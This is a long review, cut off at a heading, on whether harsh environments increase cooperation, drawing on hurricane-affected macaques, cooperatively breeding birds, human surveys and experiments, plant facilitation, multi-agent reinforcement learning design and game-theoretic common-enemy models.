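About 1,500 rhesus macaques live on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico. On 20 September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63 per cent of the island's vegetation, and five years later the tree cover was still far below its old level. From 2018 to 2021, nearly half of all daytime temperature readings in unshaded places exceeded 40°C. Shaded places were 7°C cooler on average, but very little shade remained. People gave the monkeys food and water before and after the storm, so the monkeys faced scarce shade and dangerous heat, but not famine.

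Rhesus macaques became more tolerant of one another after a storm left them with less shade, although they have a reputation as one of the most despotic primates and earlier research on scarce resources suggested that they would fight over what remained. *Rhesus macaques build new social connections after a natural disaster* (Testard, Larson and colleagues, 2021) compared the behaviour of two groups, with 66 and 93 adults, in the three years before the storm with their behaviour in the year after it. The odds of finding a monkey within two metres of another were 5.7 times as high after the storm in one group and 6.5 times as high in the other. The odds of finding it grooming or being groomed were 2.0 and 1.5 times as high. Monkeys mostly added new grooming partners and did not spend more time on old ones. The most solitary animals changed the most, by more than regression to the mean would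 produce.

*Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties* (Testard, Shergold and colleagues, 2024) is a longer follow-up that covered 790 adults in seven groups between 2013 and 2022. The average probability of finding a monkey close to another rose from 0.18 before the hurricane to 0.58 in the year after. It then fell, but stayed clearly above its old level through the end of the study. Aggression declined even though the monkeys were close together more often. The population stayed about the same size, so higher population density can't explain the change.

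Tolerant monkeys also lived longer. Of 431 adults followed after the storm, 155 died. An animal with about 13 more partners than another (one standard deviation) had a 42 per cent lower risk of death, with a wide plausible range of 14 to 60 per cent. Testard and colleagues found no such link among 617 monkeys followed before the storm, although with only 111 deaths they were less likely to detect one. Monkeys that had been intolerant before the hurricane survived longer if they changed more, while those that were already tolerant showed no clear benefit from changing further.

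In the summer of 2019, 41 per cent of the close contacts that the team recorded took place in the open, and even on cool mornings monkeys sat together almost twice as often as before the storm. Crowding into the same few patches of shade therefore seems unlikely to explain all of this contact. Monkeys that sat together in the morning also tended to do so in the afternoon, when shade was 8°C cooler than open ground. The researchers infer that the monkeys' relationships had changed, and that these relationships gave them access to shade when they needed it.

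Healthier monkeys might both live longer and find it easier to keep a place among others, which would link tolerance to survival even if tolerance didn't help monkeys survive. But closeness in the afternoon predicted survival better than closeness in the morning, which makes this explanation less likely because good health should matter equally at both times.

The macaques mainly showed a drop in conflict. Sharing shade, like sharing a plant's shelter from the wind, does not use it up, at least until the patch is full. Chasing a newcomer away would also take effort in dangerous heat. The same animals might have fought if the storm had also ended their food supply.

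This evidence also comes from one storm on one island, with no comparable troop that escaped it, and the monkeys had nowhere else to go. Massen, who was not on the research team, told the American broadcaster NPR, "There is some flexibility, but we shouldn't overestimate it" (Daniel, 2024). Elsewhere, hurricanes have broken up primate groups. According to *Hurricane-induced demographic changes in a non-human primate population*, more animals may live alone or in small, unstable groups for up to three months afterwards. *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change*, a review, describes short-term rises in contact among Atlantic spotted dolphins and red-backed fairy-wrens after disturbances, but links these rises to displacement. The animals may have met more often only because they had to move.

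Danger can also make monkeys less sociable. *Oil palm cultivation critically affects sociality in a threatened Malaysian primate* describes pig-tailed macaques that enter plantations to feed. More than 50 metres from the forest, grooming and play almost stopped. Grooming was more common at the plantation's edge than in the forest, so the rich food source does not by itself explain the decline. The authors suspect that feral dogs, birds of prey, people and rivals for valuable food made the interior too risky for a monkey to stop watching its surroundings. Grooming there may have distracted monkeys from these threats, unlike sitting together on Cayo Santiago, which helped them escape the heat.

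### Birds that help at the nest

In cooperatively breeding birds, some adults help raise chicks that aren't their own, usually their younger siblings. Walter Jetz and Dustin Rubenstein linked this habit to variable climates in *Environmental uncertainty and the global biogeography of cooperative breeding in birds* (2011). According to *Cooperation in the face of adversity*, ornithologists had suspected such a link since the 1950s, but theirs were the first data to show it globally. Cooperative breeders were especially common in places such as sub-Saharan Africa and Australia. Cockburn and Russell (2011), in *Cooperative breeding*, thought more empirical and theoretical work was needed to understand what the pattern meant for evolution.

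The obvious explanation for cooperative birds living in harsh places was that harsh conditions favour helping. A young bird that would probably fail to raise chicks alone in a dry year can still pass on some of its genes by feeding its siblings, and helpers reduce the parents' risk of losing chicks in a bad season. Cornwallis, Botero and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation facilitates the colonization of harsh environments*, pointed out two other possibilities. Cooperative birds might be better at moving into harsh places, or another factor might influence both the climate birds live in and whether they cooperate. The researchers suspected polyandry, in which females mate with several males, because it makes the chicks in a nest less closely related to the helpers.

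The study covered 4,707 species, of which 154 bred cooperatively, meaning that at least a tenth of nests had a non-breeding helper. Its index of harshness mostly measured heat and variation in rainfall between years, and the places it rated as harsh had steadier temperatures from year to year. Among the 308 species with full data, 28 per cent of those in harsh climates were cooperative, against 7 per cent in benign ones. Polyandry was not clearly related to climate, so it could not explain the pattern.

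To find out which came first, the team used the birds' family tree. Closely related species tend to live in similar climates and breed in similar ways, so researchers can work backwards from living birds and estimate how their ancestors lived at each fork in the tree. If harshness leads to cooperation, helping should have arisen more often in lineages that already lived in harsh climates. If cooperation came first, cooperative lineages should have moved into harsh climates more often than others. The estimated rates of change were:

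| Evolutionary change | Starting point | Rate (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Began to breed cooperatively | Benign climate | 0.02 ± 0.005 |
| Began to breed cooperatively | Harsh climate | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Moved from benign to harsh climate | Cooperative | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Moved from benign to harsh climate | Not cooperative | 0.02 ± 0.01 |

Helping did not evolve more often among birds in harsh climates, but cooperative birds moved into those climates about twice as readily as other birds. The ancestors of cooperative species had lived in much the same climates as the ancestors of other species. In the best-supported of the causal models compared, cooperation came before the move into harsh climates.

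A small calculation shows how this can produce a misleading map. Suppose 1,000 lineages live in a benign region and 70 of them are cooperative. At the rates in the table, 3.5 cooperative and 18.6 other lineages move to the harsh region per unit of time. About 16 per cent of the arrivals are then cooperative, compared with 7 per cent of the lineages they came from, although the harsh region has not made any bird more helpful. (This falls short of the observed 28 per cent, but it leaves out whatever happens after arrival.)

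The evidence for this order of events is good but not decisive. The standard deviations in the table are large compared with the differences between the rates. The analysis also combined data on climate, breeding and polyandry, which were complete for only 45 cooperative species, and it inferred ancient climates from where birds live now. But moving the line between "harsh" and "benign" did not change the conclusions.

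Close family ties, rather than harshness, may have started cooperation. The estimated share of broods with chicks fathered by males outside the group was 4 per cent among the ancestors of cooperative species and 20 per cent among those of other species. A helper whose mother is faithful raises full siblings, which are as closely related to it as its own chicks would be. Harshness may then have sustained cooperation. Cooperative species became polyandrous more readily in harsh climates than in benign ones. Helpers there, like the macaques on their island, may find it hard to leave. Cornwallis and colleagues suggest that they stay even when they are less closely related to the chicks, because they have little chance of breeding alone.

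Other analyses give climate a larger role. *How did bird babysitting co-ops evolve?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a study of 3,005 bird species, led by Michael Griesser, that distinguishes living in families from helping at the nest. In that account, productive environments first allowed families to stay together, and helping followed when conditions grew worse and more variable within the year. If so, harshness could favour cooperation, but only among birds that already lived in families.

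Whether a group is a family also seems to matter. Hansen Wheat, O'Connor and colleagues, in *Cooperation with nonfamily as a strategy for reproducing in variable climates*, studied birds that breed in family groups separately from those that breed with unrelated partners. Across 37 species with unrelated partners, cooperation was more common where rainfall varied more between years (a correlation of 0.34). Across 125 species that cooperate in families, it was more common where temperatures were hot and stable. A direct comparison found no clear difference between the climates the two kinds of species occupy, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because unrelated birds can form a group quickly when a bad season comes, while a family takes years to build. Taiwan yuhinas, a small songbird, breed with unrelated partners more when rain makes breeding alone difficult, and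 their groups can dissolve when conditions improve.

The yuhinas are a closer comparison to learning agents than the evolutionary family tree is. Cornwallis and colleagues studied how the capacity to cooperate evolved over millions of years, but they acknowledge studies of single species in which individuals cooperate more when conditions make it harder to breed alone. Cooperation may therefore have evolved in mild environments and still increase when conditions become harsher.

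### What surveys and experiments found in people

Lettinga and colleagues tested whether adversity is associated with less cooperation in two large surveys. They designed each analysis on half of the data, registered it publicly and then ran it on the other half. That left 17,087 parents from 45 countries in the European Values Study and 10,617 parents from 26 countries in the World Values Survey. They measured cooperation by how many kinds of organisation people volunteered for and how many kinds of political action they took, such as signing petitions or joining boycotts. They measured hardship by childhood poverty, parents' education and the early death of a parent in the European survey, and by current income in the World Values Survey.

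The direct links were weak. A one standard deviation increase in childhood adversity was associated with a 0.08 standard deviation decrease in collective action, but with a 0.13 increase when the researchers filled in missing answers statistically. Current income had no significant direct effect. Most of the association was indirect, through a third measure that combined poor self-rated health with having more children or having them earlier. The researchers interpret this combination as a sign that people are putting the present ahead of the future. The measure was strongly linked to lower collective action (−0.73 and −0.60), but people in poor health may also volunteer less because they are ill.

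The direction of cause is uncertain here as well, because people who cooperate little may do worse in life. Lettinga and colleagues cite a natural experiment that helps a little, because in it the relief from hardship came first. After a casino began to pay part of its revenue to Cherokee households, children in those households became more agreeable, a trait that goes with cooperation.

In 2018, Ember and colleagues compared whole societies and found instead that resource stress predicted more sharing beyond the household. Both findings can be true, because hardship may go with more sharing when societies are compared but with less sharing within each society. For example, every household might share in a village that often loses its harvest, while few do in a prosperous town, yet the poorest households might share least in both places. This can explain only part of the difference, since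 the surveys pooled people from dozens of countries, rich and poor.

In experiments, researchers can create the hardship themselves. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, put 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and eventually divided equally. Each unit in the pot returned only 0.4 units to the person who gave it, so a selfish player would give nothing. In the disaster versions, each round also had a chance of a check, which was 10 or 40 per cent in the main versions. If a check took place and the group had put in less than a set amount, usually 60 of its 80 units, its members lost some or all of their accumulated earnings.

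Players contributed 27 per cent more under the threat of disaster than without it. Their contributions rose over the rounds, whereas contributions in the ordinary game fell. Raising the chance of a check from 10 to 40 per cent did not significantly change contributions, although Swedish players gave more when the chance was 70 per cent. Groups still passed only 58 per cent of the checks.

The threat gave players a reason to contribute, because doing so protected their own money. Suppose all four have given 15 units in each of ten rounds, so that each has 290 units saved. A player who now gives only 10 gains 3 units but takes the group below the threshold. With a 10 per cent chance of a check that wipes out everything, this costs the player 29 units on average. Players therefore lose money by exploiting the others, but they still have reason to fear that the others will give too little. Nobody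 can give more than 20 units, so a player whose partners give nothing can't bring the group up to the threshold and does best to give nothing too.

The share of players whom the researchers classed as unconditional cooperators rose from 24 to 56 per cent. The label covers anyone who consistently gave more than half of their money whatever the others did, so the rise does not show that danger made people more generous. Players who consistently gave 15 units could have been protecting themselves, and Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson mention loss avoidance as a possible motive.

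Previous experience of disasters did not make people quicker to cooperate. Before the first check, Swedish players contributed significantly more under threat than in the ordinary game. Filipino players, whose country is much more exposed to natural disasters, did not, and they described themselves as more willing to take risks. Both groups raised their contributions after failing a check, but only from the second round afterwards. They may have delayed because they believed another check was less likely right after one, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

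Hardship may raise cooperation even when cooperating does nothing to relieve it. Taheri, Rotshtein and Beierholm (2018), in *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, had 53 young adults play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30p and mutual defection cost each 10p, while a lone defector won 50p and the partner lost 30p. Defecting therefore left a player 20p better off than cooperating, whatever the partner did. In some blocks, players also lost 20p at random in 30 per cent of rounds. These losses lowered every outcome by 6p on average and left the gain from defecting unchanged, yet players cooperated more than in blocks with random wins or no random changes. They did so only when playing against a human, not a computer. The sample was small, the losses were trivial, and about half of the 26 players asked said that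 the random wins and losses had not affected them emotionally.

### Why the human findings disagree

Lettinga and colleagues suggest that people under hardship may cooperate with kin and a small circle while withdrawing from strangers, who are more likely to cheat them. This fits the contrast between sharing in a community and signing a petition, but not the experiments in which hardship increased cooperation between strangers or people who had just met. However, the people in those experiments played repeatedly with the same partners and saw what their partners did. The macaques also found new companions, and one of the two groups in the earlier study groomed relatives less than before. Repeated contact may therefore matter more than kinship or long acquaintance.

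The results may also differ because laboratory losses are sudden, while the surveys measured years of poverty. Lettinga and colleagues note that acute stress can increase learning and motivation, whereas chronic stress can impair attention and lead to helplessness. The macaques partly support this, since their tolerance peaked in the first year. But it stayed high through years of heat, and a custom of sharing food presumably takes longer to form than a single emergency lasts, so animals and people can evidently cooperate under lasting hardship. Severity might matter too. Lettinga and colleagues mention a proposal that cooperation rises with moderate adversity and falls when adversity is severe, which is similar to the pattern in some plant studies.

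A preference for the present explains more of the pattern. Lettinga and colleagues doubt that a shorter life expectancy is enough to explain this preference, because someone who will die at 60 instead of 80 is still almost certain to be alive tomorrow. They favor the explanation that poor people lose more by waiting. A farmer without a plough can buy one with money received today and use it this season. Waiting a year for a larger sum, even a guaranteed one, means losing part of a harvest. A farmer who already has two ploughs loses little by waiting. Poverty should therefore discourage cooperation with delayed benefits, such as volunteering to build a reputation, but not cooperation with immediate benefits. For example, a shaded seat brings relief the same afternoon, and a contribution in the disaster game protects a player's savings in the same round.

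Group size would produce a similar pattern. In a group of four that needs 60 of 80 units, one person's contribution often decides whether everyone keeps their money, whereas one more signature on a national petition rarely changes the outcome. People in larger populations also have more chances to be cheated. But people in small groups usually also know their partners and see results quickly, and none of these studies varied group size while holding the hardship constant. An experimenter could do so by running the disaster game with groups of 4 and 40, keeping the savings at risk and the threshold per person the same.

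## Comparing help between plants with choices by agents

An experimenter can put identical software agents in a rich world and a poor one, which nobody can do with macaques or households. Research on plants is harder to apply to those agents, because a shrub does not choose to shade a seedling. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, argue that ecology can guide research on learning agents. In their framework, which draws on the study of human evolution, food supply and exposure to predators both alter the pressures to cooperate or compete. They propose a research programme and report no experiments. A finding about plants applies to learning agents only if the things ecologists vary and measure have counterparts in the simulation that work in the same way.

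### Stress levels and settings

For learning agents, the obvious counterpart of stress is an environment setting, such as the time an apple takes to grow back. But stress also depends on which species live in a place. Liancourt, Le Bagousse-Pinguet and colleagues (2017), in *SGH*, surveyed a likely nurse plant and its neighbours from the alpine zone down to the desert in the Trans-Himalayas. For the community as a whole, the effect of interactions peaked partway along the gradient and changed abruptly at the edge of the desert, where species with different tolerances replaced one another. But within a species, facilitation increased consistently as conditions moved away from that species' optimum. The researchers call this distance from the optimum "strain", to distinguish it from the stress in the surroundings.

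The same place can be stressful for some members of a species and ordinary for others. Espeland and Rice (2007), in *Facilitation Across Stress Gradients*, studied *Plantago erecta*, a small Californian annual that grows on both fertile ground and nutrient-poor serpentine soil. They planted seeds from each soil in both soils, with two, four or six seeds to a pot. In serpentine soil, plants from fertile ground grew larger when more neighbours had come up beside them, but plants whose parents came from serpentine got no detectable benefit from neighbours.

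A setting in a simulation can likewise change without making life harder. In the apple-picking game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues could make apples grow back faster than one agent could pick them, and beyond that point extra apples don't benefit it. To check for this, an experimenter can train an agent alone at each setting and record its return. A setting counts as harsher only if that return falls. He, Bertness and Altieri did much the same when they measured the length of a stress gradient using plants without neighbours.

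### Neighbours and partners

Removing a partner from a simulation is as easy as removing a plant from a plot, and comparing runs with and without the partner measures its effect. But the partner's behaviour may also change as the environment gets harsher. Something similar happens in the dryland model by Díaz-Sierra and colleagues. When they held the nurse plant's size fixed, its water use reduced the smaller plant's growth by the same amount at every level of rainfall. When they let the nurse grow, the reduction increased with drought, because the smaller plant shrank and left more light for the nurse, which grew larger. Part of the apparent effect of drought was therefore due to the nurse's size.

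With agents, the experimenter can freeze one partner's policy and use that partner in every world. Adding a partner that can pick apples but can't attack, share or signal also helps. The loss it causes comes from having another agent pick apples, and any further gain or loss with an unrestricted partner comes from what the agents do to each other. The two effects may not simply add together, since a partner that spends time aiming at a rival picks fewer apples.

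The comparison between plants and agents is weakest where helping leaves the helper worse off. A shrub gives shade as a by-product of having leaves, so it gains nothing by withholding it. Learning agents can usually gain by withholding help, because researchers have mostly tested them in social dilemmas. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier contrast this focus with a hypothesis that human cooperation began in situations like the Stag Hunt, which they don't count as a social dilemma, although Leibo and colleagues do. The plant findings should therefore apply best to agents whose help is also a by-product, such as one that puts out a fire near its own trees and saves its neighbour's. Where helping leaves the helper worse off, the findings may still be evidence of when a partner would be useful, but not of whether it will help.

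### Fitness and reward

Biologists often define fitness as the long-term growth rate of a lineage, but in practice they measure stand-ins such as survival, offspring or energy gained from foraging (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, 2019, *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*). The same condition can affect these measures differently. In the *Plantago* experiment, crowding slightly reduced the share of seeds that came up, left deaths unchanged and increased the growth of one group of plants. When Espeland and Rice compared final size with the number of seeds sown, they found no significant effect of crowding.

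An agent's reward has no such ambiguity, because a designer wrote it down, but it doesn't have to track anything like fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the source and meaning of a reward make no difference to the learning algorithm. They distinguish a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life, from a reward function, which supplies the signal it learns from. A good reward function leads to high fitness, but it may reward things, such as exploring, that don't themselves count as fitness.

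Cooperation can therefore come from the reward rather than the environment. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave some agents a built-in motivation to keep rewards distributed in a certain way across the group. Such agents might share in a famine where agents rewarded only for apples would not. A fair test of harshness uses the same reward function in every world and also measures something closer to fitness, such as food gathered or steps survived.

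### Selection and learning

Most removal experiments follow the same plants for only a season or two, so they involve neither selection nor learning. The closest equivalent with agents is to switch learning off and run a finished policy with and without a partner. Training agents in a poor world is more like growing plants on serpentine for many generations. In the *Plantago* result, the plants that benefited from neighbours were new to the soil, and those with a long history on it managed without. Agents with long training in a poor world might also come to need partners less, in which case adaptation would work against the effect that the stress gradient hypothesis predicts.

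An agent that has finished learning can still adjust its behaviour to its surroundings. It may attack whenever it observes few apples, much as the water fleas that Frankenhuis and colleagues describe grow defensive armour when they detect predators.

Agents also have to learn how to benefit from each other, whereas a seedling benefits from another plant's shade as soon as the sun comes out. Two agents that could survive only by taking turns guarding a store may never discover this, in which case neither benefits from having the other as a partner.

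### Net effects and counted acts

The two fields would measure different things even if every term in one had a good counterpart in the other. Ecologists measure the net effect of having a neighbour, while researchers who train agents usually count acts. In the game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues counted how often an agent fired a beam that can temporarily remove a rival. In Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase prey, they counted how many wolves were close enough to share each capture.

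The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much these measures can differ. The index is the relative interaction index from the plant studies, which is negative when a neighbour does more harm than good.

| World | Food gathered alone | Food gathered with a partner | Index | Attacks per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 100 | 60 | −40 / 160 = −0.25 | 2 |
| Poor | 10 | 8 | −2 / 18 ≈ −0.11 | 12 |

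The index rises from −0.25 to about −0.11 because the partner does less damage where there is less to take, although it never helps in either world. An ecologist could correctly report a shift in the direction the stress gradient hypothesis predicts. A computer scientist could also correctly report from the same data that scarcity causes conflict, because attacks have increased sixfold.

Neither column shows whether the agents cooperate, because the comparison is with a lone agent. Suppose two agents that ignored each other would gather 9 units each in the poor world. The pair in the table gathers 8 each, so together they lose 2 units, perhaps to fighting. To detect cooperation, an experimenter also needs a baseline of self-interested pairs.

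The choice of index also matters. Díaz-Sierra and colleagues used one index for the intensity of a neighbour's effect and another for its importance, which weighs that effect against the direct effect of stress. In the table, an agent in the poor world loses 2 units to its partner and 90 to poverty, so the partner's importance is low there, however often it attacks. In the plant model, the intensity of competition jumped to zero once the smaller plant died with or without the nurse, whereas importance faded gradually. A sudden improvement at the harshest settings may therefore mean only that no agents survive there.

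Counts can also be ambiguous. Gallien and colleagues found that helpers were rarer at the cold end of their Alpine gradient, but each one benefited a larger share of the other species. Among agents, the number that share food, the number of pairs that share and the amount they give could also change in different directions. Sometimes the setting affects the count directly. In Wolfpack, a larger capture radius led to more wolves per capture, which Leibo and colleagues took as a sign of more cooperation. Some of that rise could be automatic, because a wider radius can include more wolves even if they behave the same way.

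### What else changes when food runs short

Harsh worlds kill agents, which leaves fewer pairs that can interact. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and five form 10. If each pair fights twice in a rich world, and four times in a poor one where half of the ten agents died early, the total number of fights falls from 90 to 40 even though each pair fights twice as often.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) simulated 16 agents whose actions were chosen by a pretrained language model, and raised the food each agent had to spend per turn from 2 units to 7. Completed trades fell from 11 or 12 to 8, but the share of actions devoted to trading at least doubled. Attacks fell by about three quarters, mostly because agents died and the game ended early, which cut the total number of actions by more than two thirds, from 648 to 201.

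Dividing by the time agents spend in play corrects for this, and Leibo and colleagues did so by counting only the time when both players were present. Dividing by time doesn't correct for which agents survive. If timid agents starve first, the average survivor is more aggressive even though no agent has changed. To avoid this, an experimenter can limit the comparison to the steps before the first death, or return dead agents to the game after a fixed delay. The length of the delay matters, because an attacker can gain more the longer its rival is away.

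Scarcity also changes how often agents meet. If all the remaining apples grow in one corner, the agents crowd together there, and attacks may increase simply because someone is always in range. If the apples are thinly scattered, the agents spread out and may rarely meet. Researchers can account for this by counting acts per encounter, with an encounter defined in advance, for example as a period when two agents are close enough to attack or trade. It also helps to report the number of encounters, because agents can learn to avoid one another. Crowding is not evidence of cooperation, since agents may gather around the same food just as plants may cluster where the soil suits them.

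Finally, two groups trained with the same settings can learn different behaviour by chance. One early fight may teach a whole group to attack, after which agents no longer benefit from behaving peacefully. Experimenters therefore repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. Ten thousand test games with a single trained group measure that group's behaviour precisely, but they count as only one observation of the setting's effect. Pasichnyk ran most settings only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between them.

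### Moving trained policies between worlds

An agent that attacks in a poor world may be responding to the shortage around it, or it may have a habit from training that it would show anywhere. Testing each policy in worlds other than its own can separate the two, much as planting seeds in both soils separated the effect of the soil from the effect of a plant's ancestry. These invented figures show attacks per 100 encounters:

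| | Tested in the rich world | Tested in the poor world |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the rich world | 1 | 2 |
| Trained in the poor world | 5 | 6 |

In the full table, training in the poor world adds 4 attacks, while the immediate shortage adds only 1. A researcher who tested each group only where it trained would record 1 attack in the rich world and 6 in the poor one, and might attribute the whole difference to the immediate shortage. Leibo and colleagues took a step toward the fuller comparison in 2017, when they matched policies from rich and poor worlds against each other at many settings, although they did so to measure payoffs.

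McKee and colleagues later used a fuller design to study how well agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 versions of a game, called levels, and tested them on 100 new levels. They trained ten separate groups for each condition. Each smaller set of levels was part of the larger ones, so differences between conditions could not come from unrelated sets of levels. In all four games, agents trained on a single level did worse on new levels than on their own, but the gap almost disappeared at around 1,000 training levels. A policy trained in one poor world may therefore do badly in a rich one simply because the rich world is unfamiliar.

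The neighbours' training also mattered. In HarvestPatch, six agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking can ruin a patch. McKee and colleagues placed one agent in a group of five trained separately from it. The newcomer earned most when it had trained on few levels and the group on many, and least when the reverse was true. Perhaps broad training taught groups to leave some apples unpicked, which a newcomer trained on fewer levels could then take. This is only a guess, because the researchers measured rewards and not restraint. Still, the result shows that an agent's return in a new world depends partly on the agents around it.

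Their levels differed in layout and in how densely the apples grew, but the researchers did not arrange them from rich to poor. To test harshness, an experimenter could rank levels by what a lone agent earns on them, train separate groups on the richest levels, the poorest levels and a mixture, and then test every group at every level. The tests should include both the original groups and new groups that mix their members.

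## How a harsher environment changes the payoffs

Game theory can suggest how agents will behave after training in rich or poor worlds, because it shows how harshness changes what they gain by cooperating. Its best-known prediction is the common-enemy effect, in which cooperation rises because a harsher environment makes each agent's contribution matter more to itself. The agents need not be generous, since any benefit to their neighbours is a by-product. In *Common-enemy effects*, De Jaegher (2021) traces this idea through several disciplines, including versions in which the enemy may be nature, an individual or a rival group.

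*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) summarises a simple argument for the effect that Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin made in evolutionary biology in 1992. An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma does worse by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does, but the difference is smaller if the partner cooperates. If growing harshness makes cooperation steadily more worthwhile in both cases, cooperating first becomes the better choice with a partner who cooperates, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. If conditions get harsher still, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does.

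The argument fails if harshness makes cooperation more worthwhile when the other agent cooperates but less worthwhile when it defects. A simple example shows how this can happen.

### A store that needs defending

The numbers in this example are invented. Two neighbours share a store of food worth V = 10 to each. Each neighbour can either defend the store, which lowers their own payoff by c = 3, or stay at home. Pairs form at random from a large population in which a share p defends, and whichever choice gives the higher payoff becomes more common.

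In mild conditions, one defender is enough to save the store. A defender always keeps the store, worth V = 10, but gives up c = 3 to defend it, which leaves 7. Someone who stays at home gets 10 if the partner defends and nothing otherwise, or 10p on average, where p is the share of the population that defends. This is a game of Chicken, in which each neighbour would rather the other did the defending. The two choices earn the same when 10p = 7, so p = 0.7, or 1 − c/V in general. Defending earns more and spreads when p is below 0.7, and staying at home earns more when p is above it, so the population settles at 0.7 from any mixed start.

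If the raiders are stronger and it takes both neighbours to hold them off, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Staying at home always earns 0, because one defender can't save the store. Defending costs 3 and saves 10 only if the partner defends too, so it earns 10p − 3 on average. This is more than 0 when p is above c/V, which is 0.3 here. Defending therefore spreads to everybody if p starts above 0.3 and dies out if p starts below it.

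Harshness could instead shrink the store. If V falls to 2 and the cost stays at 3, even a defender who saves the whole store ends up with −1, so nobody defends. If one defender is enough, the neighbours miss a joint gain of 1, because spending 3 would have saved 2 for each of them, or 4 in total. If the store needs two defenders, the neighbours are better off not defending, because they would spend 6 to save 4.

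Stronger raiders can thus raise the share of defenders from 70 to 100 per cent or cut it to zero, depending on where the population starts. A poorer store only lowers the share. A higher cost of defence also discourages cooperation. If V is 10 and c rises from 3 to 6, the share of defenders in the mild world falls from 70 to 40 per cent, and the share needed for defence to spread in the harsh world rises from 30 to 60 per cent.

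### When a lone defender achieves less

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, describe two opposed effects of harshness. In the boomerang effect, an agent that abandons a cooperating partner suffers more for it. With the stronger raiders, a neighbour who deserts a defending partner loses the whole store, where before it lost nothing. In the sucker effect, an agent that cooperates alone has less to gain. A lone defender could save the whole store from the weaker raiders but saves nothing from the stronger ones.

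Which effect is stronger depends on the cost of cooperating and on complementarity, which here means the share of the good's value that the second contributor adds. Complementarity is one half when both contributors add the same amount, and 1 when the good has no value until the second contributes. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, another of De Jaegher's papers, gives the example of hunting larger prey. The larger the animal, the less one hunter achieves alone, and the more the hunters lose if one of them doesn't join in.

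For the food store, the average gain from defending instead of staying at home is

p × (value the second defender adds) + (1 − p) × (value the first defender adds) − c.

Defending spreads when this is positive and declines when it is negative. With V = 10, the results are:

| Value added by first / second defender | Cost of 3 | Cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 70% defend | 40% defend |
| 8 / 2 | 83% defend | 33% defend |
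| 5 / 5 | everyone defends | nobody defends |
| 2 / 8 | everyone, if over 17% do at the start | everyone, if over 67% do at the start |
| 0 / 10 | everyone, if over 30% do at the start | everyone, if over 60% do at the start |

De Jaegher's models of complementarity cover the range from the third row down. At a cost of 3, harshness turns certain cooperation into cooperation that depends on where the population starts, which De Jaegher calls the deterrence effect. At a cost of 6, harshness makes previously impossible cooperation possible, which is the common-enemy effect. The deterrence effect occurs at costs below 5 and the common-enemy effect at costs above 5, where 5 is the amount each defender adds when both add the same. In the harshest row, cooperation is still more likely at a cost of 3 than at a cost of 6, because it needs a starting share of only 30 per cent instead of 60.

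The first two rows extend the calculation to milder conditions, where the second defender adds less than the first. As conditions worsen down the table, cooperation at a cost of 3 rises and then becomes less secure. At a cost of 6, it disappears and then becomes possible again. An experimenter who compared only two levels of harshness could find that harshness either helps or hurts cooperation at either cost.

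### More attacks, and attacks with a target

Harshness can also mean more frequent attacks. In a second kind of model, each neighbour guards one side of a shared territory, and each attack hits a random side. The number of attacks grows while complementarity stays fixed.

Suppose that neighbours who lose one side lose half of their store, or 5 units, and that guarding a side takes 3 units. A single attack has an even chance of hitting a given side, so guarding it saves only 2.5 units on average, and nobody guards. With two attacks, the chance that at least one hits a given side is three quarters, so guarding saves 3.75 units on average, and everyone guards. There is no sucker effect, because a guard saves the same amount whether or not the partner guards too.

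The result is different if losing either side destroys the whole store. With one attack, a lone guard saves the store half the time and gains 5 on average, which makes guarding worthwhile. With two attacks, a lone guard saves the store only if both hit the guarded side, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain falls to 2.5. Guarding is then worthwhile only if enough others also guard, which puts cooperation at risk.

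De Jaegher (2017) states the general conditions in *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*. More attacks encourage cooperation when complementarity is low enough. When complementarity is high, more attacks encourage cooperation if cooperating requires a large sacrifice and discourage it if cooperating requires a small one. This assumes that the number of attacks is set outside the game. If an attacker chooses the number, the common-enemy effect remains only at the lowest levels of complementarity.

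An attacker may also choose its target. De Jaegher and Hoyer's 2012 paper compared a random disaster with an intelligent enemy, assuming that an attack on one unguarded side destroys everything and that guarding costs between half and all of the store's value. If the store is worth 10 and guarding costs 6, guarding against a single random attack is worth only 5, so nobody guards. An enemy that can see which side is unguarded will always strike there, so a player who doesn't guard loses the full 10. Guarding is then worthwhile as long as more than 60 per cent of the others do it. An intelligent enemy can therefore leave its victims better off than a random disaster would, and it might do better by committing to attack at random.

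This reverses when guarding takes little from a player's payoff. If it takes 3, everyone guards against the random attack, whereas either everyone or nobody may guard against an enemy that picks its target. Even if guarding takes 6, the neighbours may fail to coordinate. De Jaegher and Hoyer acknowledge that doing nothing is the safer choice in their Stag Hunt and that coordination often fails in laboratory experiments.

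### Unequal neighbours and benefits that can be withheld

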